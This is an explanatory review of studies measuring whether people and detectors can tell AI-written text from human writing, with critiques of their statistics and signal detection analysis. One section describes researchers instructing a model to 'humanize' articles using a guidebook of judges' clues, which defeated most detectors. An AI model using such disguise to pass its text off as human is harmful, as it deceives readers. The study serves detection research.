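Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell*, asked people to rate news articles on two sliding scales, one from human to machine and the other from legitimate to fake. Readers tend to confuse the two questions, but the study separated them because a machine can write a true story and a person can invent one. The 1,054 participants made 2,318 judgments on articles by six models. They could not reliably tell machine text from human text, whichever model had written it.

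When a text is only partly machine-written, judges can be asked to find where the machine takes over. *RoFT* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2020) does this through a website called Real or Fake Text. A person always wrote the first sentence. The judge reveals one more sentence at a time and decides whether it is still human. When the judge answers "machine", the round ends, the judge explains the choice, and the site shows where the change occurred. Because the program continues an article that a person began, the subject stays much the same after the change. The design measures how much machine text people need to read before they notice it.

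In the pilot, 200 Mechanical Turk workers read ten-sentence passages that began as New York Times articles and were continued by GROVER, a news-writing model. About a quarter of the workers failed an attention check, and removing them left 1,848 guesses. Of these, 15.8% named the exact sentence where the machine-written text began. If the boundary is equally likely to fall in any of ten places, a random guess is right 10% of the time, so the judges had some ability but were usually wrong.

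Counting only exact hits gives no credit to someone who notices the machine text one sentence late. The site therefore gave 5 points for an exact hit, fewer for later guesses depending on the delay, and none for choosing a human-written sentence. The best 5% of workers averaged 3.34 points a round, and the worst 5% averaged 0.35.

The average guess came two sentences after the boundary, and Dugan and colleagues concluded that the best models of the time could typically fool people for only one or two sentences. That average is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge who always stopped at the eighth sentence, without reading anything, would also be nearly two sentences late on average. The team argued that the guesses showed skill because far more fell after the boundary than before it, but that reasoning relies on careless judges stopping equally often at every point. The share of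 guesses exactly at the boundary is better evidence, since a habit of stopping late doesn't raise it.

Careless judges are as much of a problem here as in live games. Clark and colleagues rejected 18.6% of their participants across all their experiments, for reasons such as vague or copied explanations. Dugan and colleagues wanted a much larger study, with tens of thousands of guesses, and hoped to avoid this problem by making the task a game. They thought people who played for fun would try harder than workers whose pay depended only on finishing.

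### Eight urologists and sixty abstracts

When human and machine texts are about different things, a judge may be reacting to the subject rather than the writing. To address this, Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus*, collected four versions of every abstract (the short summary at the start of a scientific paper). The judges were urologists.

The researchers picked 15 urology papers published in 2025 or 2026. They removed the title, authors and journal, and gave the rest of each paper's content to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They gave all three models the same instructions to write a four-part abstract of 230 to 250 words using only the findings supplied. They used the ordinary paid chat services, asked once for each abstract, and edited nothing. The human version was the published abstract, with only its headings changed to match the others.

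Eight urologists, seven of them still in specialist training, each read all 60 abstracts and gave 480 verdicts in total. For each abstract they answered "human", "AI" or "unsure" and rated their confidence, the quality of the writing and its credibility from 1 to 5. The researchers left the 14 "unsure" answers out of the accuracy figures, but counting them as errors made no real difference.

| Source of abstract | Correct verdicts | Called "human" | Quality (1–5) | Average words | Average count of numerical values |
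|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 62.4% | 62.4% | 3.52 | 316 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 60.0% | 3.48 | 283 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 43.2% | 3.21 | 290 | 66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 49.1% | 3.50 | 265 | 35 |

The judges recognized 49.3% of the AI abstracts overall, but the rate differed greatly between models. They called Claude's abstracts human 60.0% of the time, almost as often as they did the human-written ones, so they could not tell the two apart. They were significantly better at recognizing GPT-5.5's abstracts than Claude's.

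The paper's statement that GPT-5.5 and Gemini "did not differ significantly from human abstracts" refers to how often the judges were right about each source, not to how human the abstracts seemed. The judges called GPT-5.5's abstracts human 43.2% of the time, compared with 62.4% for human-written abstracts.

Eight judges are also too few for firm conclusions about each model. One judge, a urologist, gave 9 of the 14 "unsure" answers. When the researchers excluded this judge, the differences between human abstracts and those by GPT-5.5 and Gemini became statistically significant, so they treat only the Claude result as stable.

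The urologists' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. At confidence levels 3 and 4, which covered 336 of the 466 definite verdicts, they were right just under 50% of the time. They were right 61.0% of the time when most confident and 66.7% when least confident, though the second figure is based on only nine verdicts. A majority view would not have been reliable either, because the urologists agreed with one another no more than chance would produce (Fleiss' kappa was −0.009).

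When the judges suspected AI, they mostly mentioned generic wording and a lack of concrete clinical detail. GPT-5.5 doesn't fit that description well. Its abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as the others, yet the judges recognized it most often and rated its writing lowest. Hack and colleagues suggest that so many numbers may have seemed mechanical.

Part of the 62.4% may come from differences in length and use of numbers. The human abstracts ranged from 135 to 572 words, while the machine ones ranged from 241 to 377 because of the length instruction, which was not followed in 35 of 45 cases. The three shortest abstracts and the longest were all human, as were the three with almost no numbers, so a judge could have recognized these as human without noticing anything about the prose.

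The urologists also all read the sixty abstracts in the same order, so the effect of an abstract can't be separated from the effect of its place in the list. Loth and colleagues found signs of fatigue after about 30 items. If the urologists also tired, the abstracts in the second half would seem harder to judge than they were. A different random order for each judge would have spread any effect of fatigue across all the texts.

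### The same experiment in another specialty

Hack also led a very similar experiment on abstracts in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine), with twenty clinicians and four models. Overall accuracy was 44.7%. Claude was again among the models that judges most often mistook for a person, while xAI's Grok was by far the easiest to recognize. Some judges were very confident in their wrong answers.

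The 44.7% is not comparable with the urologists' 49.3%, although the urology paper compares them, because the first figure covers all the abstracts and the second covers only those written by AI. Across all their definite verdicts, the urologists were right about 53% of the time.

The two panels also made opposite mistakes. The urologists were right more often about human abstracts than about AI ones, while the otolaryngologists more often took human abstracts for AI. Hack and colleagues think what seems human may depend on a specialty's conventions and on the particular texts and models. It could also depend on how suspicious each panel was.

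The two results about Claude support each other, but the studies share a lead author and nearly the same design. A flaw in the method could therefore affect both, though the urology paper treats the results as independent confirmation.

### Short stories and their labels

Scientific abstracts follow a strict pattern, which might leave little room for a person's voice, but fiction should leave more. *Bot or Not* (*Judgment and Decision Making*, 2026), by Sydney Sears and the psychologist Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, tested this with short stories.

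Participants in the first experiment rated stories without being asked to guess who wrote them. According to the preprint of *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults each read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of the actual author. This separated the effect of the text from the effect of the label. Readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing, but they also rated a story higher when they believed that a person had written it. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) puts the AI stories' lead at 6% for quality and 8% for engagement. Readers gave the highest ratings to AI stories that they believed a person had written.

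In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and guessed where each came from. They did no better than chance. People who said they knew a lot about AI did somewhat better, while those who knew a lot about fiction did not.

Press coverage blurred the two parts of the study. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that nearly 2,000 participants could not tell the difference, but those in the large first experiment only rated stories. It also reports that four in ten participants could identify the chatbot's stories. If this figure is the share of AI stories that readers correctly identified, an overall result at chance means that they also mistook about four in ten human stories for AI. They would then have answered "human" most of the time, as the judges of GPT-3 did in 2021.

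The study's weak point is its small number of stories. In the published version, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 people each read one of six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. With that many readers, the average for those six stories is precise, but it can't show that ChatGPT generally writes better fiction than people do, because three other human stories might have done better. The urology study used 60 texts but only eight judges, so its results could change with a different panel.

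### Why results vary so widely

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI output from human work in text, images or voices. Accuracy ranged from 28% to 100%. The text studies alone cover that whole range, as these examples show:

| Texts | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Translations from English into Arabic | 20 language instructors | 28% of machine translations recognized |
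| Essays in the manner of 17-year-old students | 60 trainee teachers | 49.9% correct |
| Medical school personal statements | 17 admissions readers | 56% correct |
| Academic excerpts in German | 63 university lecturers | 57% of machine texts and 64% of human texts recognized |
| Short narratives in Hungarian | 576 readers | 66% correct |
| Personal statements for a physical therapy program | 2 raters | 97% and 99% correct |
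| Poetry | 2 expert poets | 100% correct |

The two extremes are less impressive than they look. The poets each identified one AI poem, but two people guessing between two poems would both be right a quarter of the time. The instructors' 28% is only the share of machine translations they identified. They may have done worse than guessers, or they may have called nearly everything human.

Ramos concludes that people are generally not reliably better than chance at identifying AI content, and that text is the hardest medium. All three estimates for voices were clearly above 50%, as were three of seven for images and two of 24 for text.

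The review's count of two successes for text is probably too low. To see whether a result was clearly above 50%, Ramos calculated a margin of error from the number of judges rather than the number of verdicts. This avoids generalizing from two gifted readers to the public. But with only two judges, the margin is so wide that even 97% accuracy doesn't count as better than chance, so the physical therapy raters aren't among the two successes. The review supports the claim that ordinary readers usually do badly, but it is weaker evidence that nobody can do well.

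Ramos looked for an explanation in the type of text. Both of the clear successes involved media texts, such as stories and conversations, rather than technical writing. Other studies also suggest that genre matters. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers recognized 154 of 160 answers by doctors and 112 of 160 by chatbots, for an overall accuracy of 83.1%. The judges in *A moral Turing test* (2026) had themselves written short justifications of moral and other choices, and their accuracy was above chance but below 75%. Doctors' answers may have been easier to identify than abstracts because doctors can be as brief or blunt as they like, while an abstract has to follow a pattern.

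Genre alone can't explain how well judges do, however, because results differed among studies of personal statements. Two raters in physical therapy were almost always right, 17 medical school readers were right 56% of the time, and eight spine surgeons could not tell at all. The studies used different judges, applicants and machine texts, and the review doesn't separate their effects.

What judges know beforehand can matter too. In one small study in the review, women chatted with a partner who might be a person or an AI. Those warned about the AI identified their partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those not warned.

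Longer texts can be harder to judge. In *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence*, judges correctly identified the source of 76% of written answers, but the odds of a correct verdict fell by 6.1% with each additional word. At that rate, a judge with a 76% chance of being right about one answer would have about a 63% chance with an answer ten words longer. This is unexpected, since a longer text might contain more clues, and the boundary game relies on readers eventually noticing that a model is writing. Perhaps short, careless answers are easy to recognize as human, in which case the effect would be peculiar to questionnaires. A study that cut the same texts to different lengths would give a clearer answer.

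The urologists' results for Claude and GPT-5.5 show that detection depends on the model, and models also change over time. Hack and colleagues cite an early experiment by Gao and colleagues in which reviewers recognized 68% of the biomedical abstracts that ChatGPT had written. The lower figure in 2026 is consistent with newer models being harder to spot, but the judges and papers also differed.

The prompt alone can also change how human a model's writing seems, as it did for GPT-4o. Most studies of finished texts use the model's first answer to a plain request. A Temple University team did this deliberately, although its member Chein noted that AI output seems much more human once people refine it or choose the best of several attempts. The urology study also used first answers. Both studies show how well judges identify text pasted straight from a chatbot, and judges would probably do worse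 if someone had edited it.

### Matching texts and finding human ones

The clues available to a judge depend on how closely the human and machine texts match. Clark and colleagues matched theirs loosely. Every story began with "Once upon a time" but could be about anything. For news, they gave the model the headlines and first sentences of real articles, but not the articles used as the human texts. The Temple team paired each human text with a machine text of the same length and topic, such as two 30-word posts about heart disease. The urology study went further, with all four versions describing the same research.

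Closely matching human and machine texts removes accidental clues, but it can also remove real ones, because a machine may differ from a person partly in what it mentions. Hack and colleagues allowed for that difference by having the models write new abstracts from the papers. They note that having the models reword the published abstracts would have isolated style more strictly but been less realistic.

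Making texts the same length has a similar trade-off. Clark and colleagues cut every passage at the end of the first sentence after the hundredth word, so judges couldn't use length as a clue. But judges also never saw how longer texts ended. The models had particular trouble with the structure of news articles, and sometimes started a new headline before finishing the story.

Researchers now also have to establish that a person really wrote the human texts. The 15 urology papers appeared in 2025 or 2026, when many scientists had access to chatbots, and Hack and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out undisclosed AI editing. If a chatbot had polished a human abstract, a judge who noticed the edits and answered "AI" would have been marked wrong. Enough such abstracts would raise the judges' false alarm rate and make the judges seem less able than they were. The same problem might explain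 some of the human abstracts that the otolaryngologists took for AI, though no one has checked.

Using older texts avoids the risk that the human samples were edited with AI. The Temple team took its human samples from before generative AI became widely available and also ran them through detection software. But older texts may be in a model's training data, which lets the model copy them. Clark and colleagues chose recent local news for that reason in 2021, when AI editing was much less of a worry.

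Screening the human samples with detectors has a drawback, because some people write in a way that software mistakes for AI. If researchers drop those samples, the remaining human texts are the ones that look most clearly human. The judges' task is then easier than it would be with a fair selection, and their false alarm rate comes out too low.

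## Judges with experience, training or feedback

Most experiments recruit judges who are easy to reach or who know the subject of the texts, yet surveys of this research often state flatly that people can't tell machine text from human text. Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), for example, write in *Detecting AI-Generated Text* that people "cannot reliably distinguish" the two. In one study that Ramos reviewed, twenty experienced oral surgeons read full-length manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right 54% of the time. Oral surgeons know what a paper on jaw surgery should contain, but may have no idea how a language model writes. In another study, 45 licensed mental health clinicians could not tell a chatbot's advice from an expert's.

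### Five frequent users and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for judges who could recognise language-model text. They took 150 non-fiction articles, mostly under 1,000 words, from eight American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and had a language model write its own version of each from the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length. The judges, freelancers hired online, read the texts in random order without titles. They did not know that the articles came in pairs, and they were not told which of their answers were right. For each text they answered "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and wrote a paragraph of reasons.

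Russell and colleagues began with five judges and 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the judges did little better than guessing, with a hit rate of 57% and a false alarm rate of about 52%. The fifth, who used language models every day to edit machine text, was right almost every time. The researchers then recruited four more people with a similar background. Together, these five "experts" had a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 3%. They were only slightly more confident than the four non-experts, with average ratings of 4.4 and 4.0.

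The experts then judged four more batches of 60 new articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the machine articles in the second batch. GPT-4o wrote those in the third, then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. Those in the fourth came from o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released while the experiments were under way. For the fifth, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they looked for, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that a reader with the guidebook would not recognize as machine-written. They called this "humanizing" the text.

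The table gives hit rates for each batch and, in the last column, the false alarm rate over all 150 human articles.

| Judge or detector | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | GPT-4o paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro humanized | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the five | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |
| Expert 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| Expert 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
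| Expert 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| Expert 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Pangram (humanizer version) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 97% | 100% | 77% | 47% | 1% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93% | 60% | 73% | 7% | 1% |

The majority was wrong about one article in 300, an o1-pro piece on the search for a hidden planet in the outer solar system.

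Pangram, a commercial program, was the only detector about as accurate as the panel. The version in the table, which its makers had trained to catch humanized text, made five errors and the panel made one, a difference too small to show that the people were better. GPTZero, also commercial, missed more than half of the humanized articles, and the free program Binoculars missed nearly all of them. Russell and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to act as a detector. It caught at best 78% of the machine-written articles, and only one of the 30 humanized ones.

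The panel was slow and expensive by comparison. Each judge assessed 8 to 12 articles an hour, and five verdicts on one article cost about $14.

### What the skilled judges noticed

The experts' explanations mentioned vocabulary most often (53% of the time), then sentence structure (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), originality (24%) and quotations (22%). They had learned which words the models of the time overused, such as "testament", "crucial" and "vibrant". They also noticed lists of exactly three items, sentences like "it's not just this, it's this", and cheerful endings that repeated the article. Human journalists kept writing "says", while the models also used "notes" and "explains".

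The names of invented experts were another giveaway. "Emily" or "Sarah" appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's, but only Expert 1 noticed this. In one explanation, a human article got "bonus points for none of them being named Emily".

The non-experts paid attention to many of the same things but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts watched for particular words. They expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines, but the human articles had more. They also took any neutral tone as a sign of AI, so they mistook many human articles for AI.

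Paraphrasing left these clues in place and may have added to them. Experts mentioned typical AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations of paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for ordinary GPT-4o articles. This makes sense, since GPT-4o did the paraphrasing. Humanizing removed more of the vocabulary but left habits such as giving everyone the title "Dr." or "Prof."

The same clues also caused errors. Human journalists write "crucial" and "delve" too, and when judges mistook a human article for machine text, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary. Expert 2, who relied heavily on word lists and had never used Claude, missed 6 of the 30 machine articles in the Claude batch and labeled 9 of the 30 human ones machine-written.

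Expert 3 did much worse. This judge treated contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer, but o1-pro used all of them. Expert 3 caught 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the humanized ones. The other judges relied on different clues and outvoted these mistakes. A panel of three judges like Expert 3 would have missed most of the o1-pro articles.

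### How the experts were chosen

The paper's appendix shows that Russell and colleagues screened their judges with a test, although the main text gives the impression that people with the right background simply turned out to be good at the task. They recruited ten people who used language models frequently, had edited the models' output, and had worked as editors or writers. Each first judged five difficult articles, each of which at most two of the original five judges had got right. Five of the ten got at least four right and went on to the rest of the first batch, where four of them reached the required 90%.

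Six of ten people with the right background therefore didn't qualify. The paper's title is broader than this supports, because it describes frequent users in general and the experts were only the frequent users who passed a test. But the six may not have been bad judges, since someone who is right 70% of the time on such difficult articles would fail the five-article screen nearly half the time.

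Choosing judges by their scores and then reporting those scores makes the judges look better than they are. This affects the first batch, which was used both to select the experts and as the first experiment. It doesn't affect the other 240 articles, which weren't used for selection, and the experts' majority vote was wrong on only one of those. Based on the published rates, the experts' average individual accuracy fell from 95% in the first batch to 90% in the other four, mostly because of Experts 2 and 3. Some of that fall is probably regression to the mean after selection, and some is due to harder texts.

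The small number of judges is a more serious problem. Three hundred articles are enough to estimate precisely how well these five people do, but not how many others could match them. If one expert in five can become much less accurate when a new model comes out, a different panel of five might include two or three who do.

The best independent evidence that experienced judges can identify language-model text comes from *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025). The 19 judges were language-model researchers or practitioners who each judged texts in their native language. Across 16 datasets in nine languages, they were right 87.6% of the time on average. Five of them judged the same set of Chinese questions and answers, and each scored 99% or 100%.

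These figures somewhat overstate the judges' ability, because most tasks let them compare a human text and a machine text side by side, and some judges saw labelled examples first. Even these judges sometimes did little better than guessing, scoring 50.1% on single short tweets in Arabic dialects and 50.7% on pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia passages. Wang and colleagues attribute these scores to the shortness of the tweets and the amount of Wikipedia in training data. They did not test ordinary readers on the same texts, so their study shows that experienced people can do well but not that experience was the reason.

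*How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* (Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) cites a smaller piece of evidence from the medical journal *Stroke*. The journal's editorial board had difficulty telling human essays from machine-written ones, but members who had used language models were more accurate.

### Learning from feedback

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges can improve within a single session. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of each of 672 Czech texts, ranging from fiction to blogs, and asked it to continue in the same style. A judge then saw about 100 words of the machine's continuation next to about 100 words of the real one and had to pick the human text.

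The 254 judges, mostly university students and graduates, each assessed 17 randomly chosen pairs, plus three as attention checks. They also said which text was easier to read and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Half learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the others learned their results only at the end.

Judges without feedback were right 55.4% of the time, and judges with feedback 65.1%. The second figure includes the early pairs, when the judges had learned little, so it understates the effect of feedback. In the researchers' statistical model, each further pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5% in the feedback group and had no clear effect in the other. At that rate, a judge who started at 55% accuracy would reach about 74% after 16 more pairs. The actual results were much noisier than this steady rise, but the feedback group was consistently ahead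 in the second half.

Judges were about equally confident on average with feedback (4.2) and without it (4.3), but feedback changed when they were confident. Without feedback, judges became less accurate as their confidence rose, and at the highest rating they were right less than half the time. Judges with feedback were much more accurate at the highest rating. A teacher who has not been shown which of their past judgments were wrong, and who acts only when they feel certain, could therefore be acting on their worst judgments.

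Several judges without feedback were wrong repeatedly, which bad luck alone doesn't easily explain. Milička and colleagues think these judges were following a mistaken rule. It may have been that the easier text to read is the human one, which judges tended to assume. When asked about readability, judges found the human text easier in only about 30% of pairs, so someone who always applied this rule would be right about 30% of the time.

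Judges without feedback also expected machine text to be formal, static and tightly connected. This expectation helped them when GPT-4o's passage fit the stereotype and misled them when the human passage did. No judge who received feedback was consistently wrong, presumably because they soon dropped rules that kept failing.

The researchers told judges only whether they were right and which text was which, without explaining which clues to use. This produced a larger gain than the short lessons Clark and colleagues gave their judges in 2021, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different texts and models. Milička and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, using texts such as dating and Airbnb profiles, in which feedback did not improve accuracy.

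Feedback may also explain how Russell and colleagues' experts got their skill. People rarely find out whether a suspicious email or essay came from a machine, but someone who edits ChatGPT's drafts for a living sees hundreds of texts whose source they know. Neither study tested this idea, but it would explain why one of the non-experts, who worked in finance and used language models every day for tasks other than writing, did no better than the other non-experts.

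### When experience doesn't help

Other studies have found that frequent AI use makes no difference to judges' accuracy. Milička and colleagues asked their judges how often they used language models, and the answers did not predict accuracy in either group. Jones and Bergen found no effect in their live tests either.

Zaitsu and colleagues asked 390 Japanese adults how often they used language models for writing and had them judge eight public comments on the same government proposal, one written by a person and seven by different models. Frequency of use again had no clear effect. The judges recognized 43.7% of the machine comments, but the study counted "neither AI nor human for certain" as a wrong answer, so someone guessing would score below 50%. With only eight texts per person, one of them human, the study would have had trouble detecting a modest benefit from experience.

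Zaitsu and colleagues grouped the judges by how they explained their choices. Those who went by a feeling were right 41% of the time, those who looked at phrasing and sentence endings 43%, and those who considered the whole text 45%. A more careful method therefore did very little to help people who didn't know what to look for.

Part of the disagreement with Russell and colleagues comes from what counts as experience. Asking a chatbot for recipes every day does little to prepare someone to recognize its prose. Selection also contributes, because Jones and Bergen looked for a trend across all participants, while Russell and colleagues kept only people who had passed a test. If Russell and colleagues had kept all ten of their experienced recruits, the link between experience and accuracy would probably have looked weaker.

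The texts also differed in length. Russell and colleagues' articles averaged roughly 700 words, long enough to include a formulaic introduction, several invented quotations and a tidy ending. Milička and colleagues showed judges about 100 words from the middle of a text, and a live chat consists of short messages. But length alone doesn't help judges who don't know the clues, since the oral surgeons scored 54% on full manuscripts.

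In live tests, the machine is also instructed to fool the judge. The persona that fooled Jones and Bergen's interrogators wrote short messages in slang, so most of the experts' clues could not appear. Most of Russell and colleagues' machine articles were in the model's default style, which their experts had spent years reading. The exception was the humanized batch, but four of the five experts still recognized at least 87% of those articles. This suggests that length and familiar subject matter helped the experts to some extent, even against a machine told to disguise its writing. Giving the same experienced judges both articles and live chats would show how much each difference matters.

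Traits other than experience with language models may also separate good judges from bad ones. The Temple University team found that people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, were more accurate. Loth and colleagues found that judges of news articles who rated their own domain expertise higher were also more accurate (r = 0.35), a correlation that accounts for about an eighth of the variation in accuracy.

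### Clues that go out of date

Russell and colleagues' 2025 study used only models that are now old, and no one seems to have repeated it with models from 2026. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicious Amazon reviews, still relies on the 2025 study for its claim that people who write with language models every day can spot model-written text.

There are reasons to expect judges to do worse now. One of the experts did badly against o1-pro, the first reasoning model they were tested on. In January 2025, Zaitsu and colleagues' judges recognized 42% of the comments by GPT-4o but only 25% of those by o1, the model on which o1-pro is based. Features that judges associate with human writing can also become more common in model text. Wang and colleagues' judges considered concrete detail, including numbers, a mark of human writing, but in the 2026 urology experiment, GPT-5.5's abstracts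 had about twice as many numbers as the human ones.

Further training that changes a model's style may be a larger problem for skilled judges. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), writers read passages by models that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on high-quality books. One writer, who claimed to be "pretty good at identifying AI-generated essays", found the results "surprising and frightening". Another said they had never thought a machine capable of style. Both had just learned that they had preferred machine writing. Their reactions don't measure how accurately they could identify it, but they suggest that experience with a chatbot's usual style may not help judges recognize text from a model trained to write in another.

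Chatbots from the leading companies, however, evidently still leave marks on what they write. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked current models to act as judges and explain their verdicts. Given a single story or article by an Anthropic, OpenAI or Google model, the best of these judges named the right company 98% of the time. The explanations matched traits of AI writing that earlier researchers had described. Nobody has yet tested whether experienced editors can see these marks.

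## Scoring judges against chance

A model that identifies the company behind a story 98% of the time performs clearly better than chance. Human panels mostly score between 45% and 65%, where the choice of baseline can decide whether a panel appears to have succeeded or failed.

### Four ways to guess

The eight urologists faced three machine abstracts for every human one. Leaving out the "unsure" answers, Hack and colleagues had 349 verdicts on machine abstracts, of which 172 were right, and 117 on human abstracts, of which 73 were right. That makes 245 out of 466, or 52.6%. Someone who couldn't tell the sources apart could have reached very different scores on the same set, depending on how they guessed:

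| Way of answering | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always "AI" | 74.9% |
| Toss a fair coin | 50.0% |
| "AI" at random 46.4% of the time, as often as the urologists said it | 48.2% |
| Always "human" | 25.1% |

One formula produces all four rows. If a share *p* of the texts is machine-written and a judge answers "AI" with probability *q* regardless of the text, the judge's expected accuracy is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Here *p* is 0.749.

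The panel did slightly better than coin flips, much worse than a rule that requires no reading, and 4.4 points better than it would have by assigning the same mix of verdicts at random. If all 466 verdicts were independent, luck could easily explain the gap from coin flips (p ≈ 0.27), but less easily the 4.4-point gap (p ≈ 0.03). Whether the panel did better than chance therefore depends on the baseline.

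The 75% baseline is fair for a judge who knows the mix and only wants to be right as often as possible. It is a strange standard for a journal editor, because answering "AI" every time accuses every human author. To test whether the verdicts had any connection with the source, a better baseline is the accuracy the judges would get by saying "AI" just as often but at random. Their actual accuracy exceeds this baseline by 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*H* − *F*), where *p* is the share of machine texts, *H* is the hit rate and *F* is the false alarm rate. A panel therefore beats the baseline exactly when it says "AI" more often about machine texts than about human ones.

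Changing the mix of human and machine texts also changes judges' scores, even if their ability stays the same. The urologists' rates of correct answers on human and machine abstracts would have given an overall accuracy of 55.8% if the two kinds had been equally common, and 61% if nine in ten abstracts had been human.

### Separating ability from habit

A judge's accuracy depends on both how well they can tell human from machine text and how readily they say "machine". The second factor, called response bias, also affects radiologists. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) recount in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that in 1949 a president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Researchers later found that this was partly because some radiologists needed less evidence than others to report a problem.

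Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability to tell human and machine texts apart from the judge's bias toward one answer. In this model, each text gives the judge an impression of how machine-like it is. Because texts vary, the impressions from human texts form a bell curve. Those from machine texts form another, which lies further toward the machine-like end if the judge has any ability. The judge answers "machine" whenever an impression passes a personal threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both the hit rate and the false alarm rate but doesn't change the distance between the curves. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is that distance in standard deviations. The bias measure *c* is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves.

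d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½(z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A judge with a d′ of 0 can't tell human text from machine text. A positive *c* means the judge leans toward answering "human", and a negative *c* means the judge leans toward "machine".

The urologists had a hit rate of 0.493 and a false alarm rate of 0.376, which correspond to z-values of −0.02 and −0.32. Subtracting the second z-value from the first gives a d′ of 0.30, and minus half their sum gives a *c* of 0.17. They were a little better than chance at telling the texts apart and leaned slightly toward answering "human".

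A d′ of 0.30 means that the two curves overlap by nearly 90%, which is why 75% was so hard to beat. Three in four abstracts were machine-written and judges could barely tell the two kinds apart, so a judge aiming for the highest possible accuracy should have said "AI" practically every time. An impression that an abstract was human would almost never have been strong enough to outweigh the odds.

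Because d′ doesn't depend on the mix of texts, it allows a rough comparison of panels that worked under different conditions. The table shows the results of applying the formulas to the hit rates and false alarm rates from earlier sections. The last column gives the accuracy the theory predicts from each d′ if the same judges had seen one human and one machine text side by side.

| Judges | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | *c* | Predicted accuracy with pairs |
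|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four non-experts reading articles | 57% | 52% | 0.13 | −0.11 | 54% |
| Eight urologists reading abstracts | 49% | 38% | 0.30 | 0.17 | 58% |
| Interrogators of GPT-4 in 2024 | 46% | 33% | 0.34 | 0.27 | 59% |
| Players of *Human or Not?* | 60% | 27% | 0.87 | 0.18 | 73% |
| Five experts reading articles | 93% | 3% | 3.36 | 0.20 | 99% |

The urologists and the interrogators of GPT-4 come out almost level, though one group read scientific abstracts and the other held five-minute chats.

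People who don't often work with d′ can misjudge its size. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content*, where people rated how likely news items, social media posts and phishing messages were to be AI-made. They describe the average d′ of 1.64 as slightly better than random guessing, but an unbiased judge with that d′ would be right 79% of the time. For text-only social media posts, the d′ was 0.87, equivalent to 67% accuracy. Posts that combined text with images were much easier to judge, with a d′ of 2.83, and participants often cited a mismatch between the text and the images.

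Calculating bias also changes the interpretation of the urology paper's main test, which found that judges were significantly more accurate on human abstracts (62.4%) than on AI abstracts (49.3%; p = 0.011). That difference measures the judges' bias toward answering "human", because an unbiased judge is equally accurate on both kinds of text, regardless of skill.

The urologists called Claude's abstracts human almost as often as the published ones, so the d′ for Claude was only 0.06. They correctly identified 62% of the human abstracts and 40% of Claude's. Someone who answered "human" at random 61% of the time would have identified about 61% and 39%. The highly significant gap between the urologists' scores (p = 0.003) is what random guessing with a bias toward "human" produces. The d′ was 0.34 for Gemini and 0.49 for GPT-5.5.

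Hack and colleagues argue that a tendency to answer "human" can't explain their results, because it would have affected all three models equally. This is a good argument about the difference between Claude and GPT-5.5, but it doesn't apply to the comparison between Claude and the human abstracts.

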